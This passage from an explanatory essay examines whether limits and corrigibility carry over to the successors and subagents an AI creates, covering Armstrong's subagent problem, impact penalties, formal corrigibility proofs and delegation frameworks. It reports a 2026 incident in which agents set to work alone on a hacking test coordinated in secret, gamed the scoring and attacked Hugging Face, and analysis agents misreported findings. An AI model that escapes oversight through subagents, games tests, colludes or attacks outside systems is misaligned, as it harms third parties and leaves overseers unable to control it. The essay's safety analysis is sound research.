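Salib says that exact copies may end up as competitors too, and that even large groups with the same goals can act in ways no member intended. He grants that faster hardware is a fairly low risk, but suggests that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities.

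He argues that whether an AI would act on these fears depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities. Recognising the risk is easiest, he argues, because most people can do it, while improving AI is harder and aligning the improved system is hardest. In that case, an AI would reach roughly human ability, see the danger and stop improving AI until it had solved the alignment problem. He predicts a plateau at that level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

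*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite, that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that improvement is useful in this way, so the disagreement is over whether the benefit outweighs the risk of losing the goal, which depends on the AI's alternatives. If an AI expects its makers to replace it next month with a system that shares none of its goals, a successor with even a 30% chance of sharing them is the better option. Humans have accepted a similar gamble. Salib notes that they keep building more capable AI despite understanding the danger, partly because each developer fears that others will go ahead anyway. He thinks AIs might cooperate better than humans, since they may be few and able to inspect one another's code.

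Salib's prediction covers only what AIs would choose for themselves, and an AI's reluctance may also make no difference. A commenter in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively...* agrees that an AI could become dangerous before it can build a stronger one that shares its values. But the commenter expects the AI's makers to have it work on improvements regardless, and says this has in some ways already started.

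### Small programs and bounded services

Salib's argument is about successors more capable than their creator. The reply to the diversity argument requires only specialised programs, and an AI that refuses to build a rival might still build many of these. Gans had modelled this possibility formally. In his model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones have. An agent loses control of an AI it switches on if the AI is stronger than its creator, has different interests, and wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker than its creator hold. Gans also assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.

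Under these assumptions, a paperclip AI never switches on a specialist in acquiring power, because the specialist would take the AI's resources. Instructing the specialist to hand everything over would not help much. The specialist could never be sure that its job was finished, and switching itself off is irreversible, so it would have reason to keep running and using resources. But the paperclip AI does switch on specialists in research. They have no power of their own, so the AI can withhold resources from them.

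Gans assumes that an AI can improve only through specialists and that it cannot solve the alignment problem. Salib regards both assumptions as highly debatable, but the reply does not depend much on either. It is about specialists anyway, and a creator that had solved alignment would have even less to fear from them. The assumption that research confers no power is more doubtful. A useful research agent may need money, laboratory equipment or internet access, and some discoveries, such as a flaw in widely used software, themselves confer power.

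Gans adds that a research specialist would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, because it would face the same danger. To recognise that danger, by Salib's account, the specialist would have to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system could have different ones. A narrow program may understand neither. Making sub-programs small removes much of the direct threat they pose, but it also removes the caution that might stop them from creating something worse.

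Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the most developed account of how to get great capability out of limited programs. Drexler argues that highly capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with long-range plans. Each service would do a particular task with limited time and resources and then deliver its result, as a translation system does. Developing new AI could be divided in the same way, with some services proposing designs and others testing them. A system can be superhuman at its task without having any goals for what happens after the task is done.

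Limits like this work even when the sub-program's goal is wrong. If the baker gives her apprentice 20 points to spend instead of 100, he buys 20 sacks and she makes her full gain of 40, even though he would have liked to buy more. He doesn't have to know or care what the flour is for, but she has to know roughly how much she needs. A creator sending a program into an unfamiliar region often won't know this, and a tight limit may end the search before it finds anything.

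The creator can run many such services, but limiting each one does not limit their total if they can create others. Suppose each program may run at most 100 evaluations but may also start ten programs under the same rules. Four levels down there are 10,000 programs, which can run a million evaluations between them. The creator would need a limit for the whole tree, and every program would have to pass it on to the programs it starts.

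## Whether limits on a system also bind what it creates

A creator that sets no limit for its whole tree of sub-programs may waste its own resources. The people responsible for the creator face a greater risk, because they usually write their limits with one system in mind. Suppose a bakery's owner tells the baker to buy no more than 20 sacks of flour a week. The baker takes on an apprentice who also buys flour, and the bakery ends up with 100 sacks. The baker has still followed the rule as written, because it covered only the baker's own purchases.

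### The subagent problem

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these questions at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this the subagent problem. His main example in *The subagent problem is really hard* is the off switch. Designers can easily install one, and he thinks they can also give an AI a motive to let people press it. But if the AI has already made other agents to carry on its task, switching off the original AI achieves little. Limits on computing time or energy have the same weakness if they apply only to the original AI.

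The obvious fix, extending each rule to "any subagent", requires a definition of "subagent". Armstrong asks whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally exchange messages. A narrow definition will leave some of these out, but a very wide one would include anybody who acts on the AI's advice, so the AI could hardly do anything useful without breaking the rule.

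Armstrong's best definition of a subagent so far is something that reacts to events and can plan. For example, a subagent would try to divert a meteor heading for Earth, whereas an ordinary natural process would not. He does not think the definition holds up, because the AI could design its subagents not to "react" in whatever sense the rule used.

Limits are easy to apply when an orchestrator starts a sub-agent by calling a function its developers wrote, because the developers can count the calls and attach limits to each one. The definition of what a system creates matters for everything else an AI might set in motion.

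Armstrong also writes that creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good idea for an AI, whatever it wants. Salib, by contrast, argues that an AI would fear its own successors. One commenter on Armstrong's post argues that a powerful mind can lack the ability to make such subagents, since humans who build AI are trying to make subagents that follow their goals and find it very hard. Another replies that humans would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their own brains. An AI may be able to copy itself, so the difficulty of alignment is more likely to deter it from building new designs than from running copies.

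### Passing on the willingness to accept correction

With Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Armstrong wrote *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that set out what people should want from a correctable AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), restates the paper's requirements:

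- The AI shuts down when asked.
- It does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button.
- It does not try to get its own button pressed.
- Any sub-agents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- It otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

Under the requirement about sub-agents and successors, whether a system complies depends on what it builds. An owner who adopted this rule would not have to foresee that a baker might hire an apprentice, because a baker who hired one who ignored the owner would be breaking the rule herself. However, MIRI reported that no proposal had yet met all the requirements.

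An AI can accept correction itself and still have no reason to build subagents that accept it. Suppose a baker wants to make rye today but will switch to white bread if the owner changes the order tomorrow. Today, the best way for her to get rye is to tell her apprentice to bake it and ignore later messages. If the order changes, the apprentice will keep baking rye after she has switched. Armstrong's post argues that corrigible agents in general do not currently want subagents that would obey the agents' own future preferences.

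He examines the requirement further in *Corrigibility thoughts I* and concludes that the AI must care at least a little about every possible goal, unless extra options can reduce its expected utility. A baker who places no value on white bread would trade the last of the white flour for one more crumb of rye, and if the owner wanted white bread the next day, nobody could make it. If the baker valued white bread a little, she would refuse that trade but would still give up the flour for a larger amount of rye.

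### Penalties on side effects

Designers can avoid having to define subagents by penalising an AI's effects. Armstrong explains that most methods of this kind limit how much influence the AI has, whether it acts directly or through something it made, without forbidding it to create subagents or requiring it to remove them. It then matters less whether, for example, a corporation counts as a subagent.

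The version that Nayebi uses compares the expected result of an action with the expected result of doing nothing:

penalty = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_k|) / k

where each d is the change in one of k measures that the designer has chosen. Suppose the owner of the bakery chooses three. If the baker starts a large batch of rye, the chance that the owner can close the shop on request falls from 1 to 0.9, the chance of having enough flour tomorrow falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance that the oven still works stays at 0.95. The penalty is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17.

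Created agents make such a penalty harder to design. The formula covers only the next step. Taking on an apprentice may change none of the three chances by the end of the day, though his work could change all of them within a month. The designer therefore has to predict what the apprentice will do, or give him a penalty of his own. If the owner tracks only what the baker can do, the figures will also leave out anything the apprentice becomes able to do.

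Armstrong thinks these methods are a real improvement but worries that they may not be robust. If the definition of influence has gaps, any agents the AI created will still be running when someone discovers those gaps. He thinks the most promising way to control subagents is to motivate the AI to leave no detectable trace of itself in the future, since its subagents would presumably be traces too. Under this approach, a search program would need an exception for its results.

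Arbital is more pessimistic about penalties in general because of what it calls the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Penalising one way of reaching a goal doesn't remove the goal, so the agent has reason to choose the most similar way that isn't penalised. Adding a penalty each time a problem is found is therefore unlikely to make an agent corrigible.

### Two formal proposals

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a procedure for making an AI's goal corrigible, which is meant to remove the AI's reason to resist correction. An AI normally resists a change to its goal because it expects the change to reduce its reward by its current standard. Under the procedure, the AI predicts the reward it would earn if it could prevent the change without giving anything up, and it receives that predicted reward if it accepts the change. An apprentice who expects 10 points for finishing a batch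 of rye would receive the 10 points even if the baker stopped him halfway, so he would have no reason to argue. The AI pursues each reward without regard to later ones, since it might otherwise find a longer-term reason to resist.

*Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method works for any goal that can be made corrigible, without reducing performance, and that a modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents a corrigible agent creates, and to the agents those create. The supporting experiments use gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares. The paper's 2026 version also reports corrigible behaviour in language models that received the goal in their instructions. These results are encouraging but early, because following an instruction to be corrigible is much easier than building a capable new agent that is also corrigible.

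Nayebi takes a different approach, giving the AI five separate values and adding them with unequal weights:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The values, from most to least heavily weighted, are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no success at the task can make up for a breach of the safety values. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the AI can act, wait for a human's answer, or switch itself off, the best policy is always to wait and to tell the truth.

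To cover created agents, he extends the game to many rounds and adds an action called "spawn", which starts a new agent. He defines the new agent as inheriting all five values, so the requirement about created agents holds by assumption. The proof shows what follows if inheritance works, but not how to make it work. It also covers only agents that the AI starts with this action. A corporation or an employee would inherit nothing, so Armstrong's question about definitions remains.

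Nayebi also limits the damage from small mistakes in learning the values. Over T rounds, the chance that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where ε measures errors in learning and planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the value the AI places on a reward one round later as a fraction of the same reward now.

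This result requires γ to be below 1/9, so it covers only an AI that cares very little about anything beyond the next round. The limit follows from three safety margins, which must each exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄)γ/(1 − γ). One of those margins is at most α₄, and the four weights add up to more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. A γ this small also makes the bound's bracketed sum grow more than ninefold with each extra round. With γ = 0.1, the sum passes a billion by the tenth round. The bound is therefore informative over many rounds only if the AI has learned its values almost perfectly.

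Even perfect corrigibility does not ensure good results. Nayebi shows that a corrigible AI can do harm on average, and relies on a vigilant human to switch it off when its plans look worse than stopping. Supervising a large group of agents this way would take a lot of work. Kimi's K2.6 can coordinate 4,000 steps on a task, so if every step needed approval, someone would have to answer 4,000 requests.

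A person who does not trust inheritance might instead want to inspect each created program. Nayebi proves that no inspection method can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Individual programs can still be simple enough to check. An owner can read a list of 240 loaves to the end, and Nayebi argues that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is practical. People can therefore check an AI's creations much more easily if it may create only fixed routines or short-running programs.

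### Authority that narrows at each step

A more practical approach is to control what created agents can use, whatever their motives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that pass tasks to one another and to people. Under these rules, an agent that passes on part of its task also passes on only the permissions that part requires. If the baker has keys to the shop, the flour store and the till, she gives her apprentice only the flour store key when she sends him for flour. If he sends a friend instead, he can't pass on the key to the till, because he never had it.

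An agent might be permitted to read certain records but not change them, or to use a tool only while its task lasts. The framework also controls who may grant permissions, because an agent that is good at its own job may be a poor judge of other agents. An agent may have to ask an outside checker before it delegates. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system cancels permissions all the way down the chain of delegation.

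Rules that restrict access to a resource largely avoid the problem of defining a subagent, because they block any program that lacks permission, whether or not it counts as a subagent. However, they protect only the resources they cover, so an agent that can get money or computing power elsewhere can avoid them.

Narrowing each program's permissions does not limit how much a program and all its descendants can use in total, so a limit on total use has to be divided among them. If a program allowed 100 evaluations gives 10 of them to each of ten sub-programs, and those divide their shares in the same way, all the programs together can never run more than 100.

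Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to remain responsible for work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B answers to A for everything, including C's mistakes. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A checks both B's own work and the evidence that B checked C's. This spares A from watching every agent, but A depends on B's skill as a supervisor. If each report is accurate 95% of the time and the errors are independent, information that passes through four reports arrives intact only about 81% of the time.

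In long chains of delegation, the person who made the original request cannot reasonably check everyone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. In their framework, a permanent record shows who delegated what to whom. An AI cannot pay for damage unless it or its operator has money at stake, so they propose that agents post a bond before starting work. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame for results that person cannot control.

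Agents may also pass on bad instructions because nothing plainly forbids them. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the range of orders that employees carry out without thinking. A small misunderstanding can then spread from one agent to the next, so Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests and sometimes ask a human. If agents ask too often, people will start approving requests without reading them, so the framework reserves most questions for uncertain or important steps.

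Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but do not report a test of it, and one of its rules would restrict the searches that the reply to the diversity argument depends on. Under this rule, an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and must otherwise divide the task into parts that someone can verify. A mathematical proof easily meets this requirement, but a discovery in the creator's own blind spot meets it only if someone or something other than the creator can judge it.

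### Agents that were supposed to be independent

Rules about who may delegate to whom assume that the chain of delegation is known. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed chains that nobody had planned. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

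METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with a member of Redwood Research. The agents that started communicating usually had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check their methods as well as their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Many recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

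OpenAI launched these agents itself, so the incident is not an example of a system escaping its limits by making sub-agents. However, the agents did start delegating to one another. One became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. A record of only the tasks OpenAI assigned would have missed this delegation.

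About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single model, so they probably shared many weaknesses before they communicated. Communication then spread ideas and mistakes among them. A creator that treated agreement among such sub-programs as independent confirmation would be counting the same opinion many times.

Competition could fail as a safeguard for similar reasons. The theory of delegated search assumes that an agent gains nothing when a rival's proposal wins. At OpenAI, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help other agents. In earlier tests of agent teams, a central orchestrator's checks caught many mistakes that agents working separately let through, but those mistakes were not coordinated.

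The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched, and most of them seem to have started with a task that could not be done honestly, so their behaviour does not show that sub-agents usually conspire. Agents with feasible tasks might have had little reason to look for one another. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them readier to accept assignments from strangers, but METR did not investigate that explanation. Still, of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

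METR relays statements by OpenAI that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the list of questions with the investigators. It could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The amount of material was a larger difficulty. Three people had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident.

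The analysis agents used about $400,000 of computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages, far more than the investigators could check. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis agents had lied, but it still concluded that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without them in the time available.
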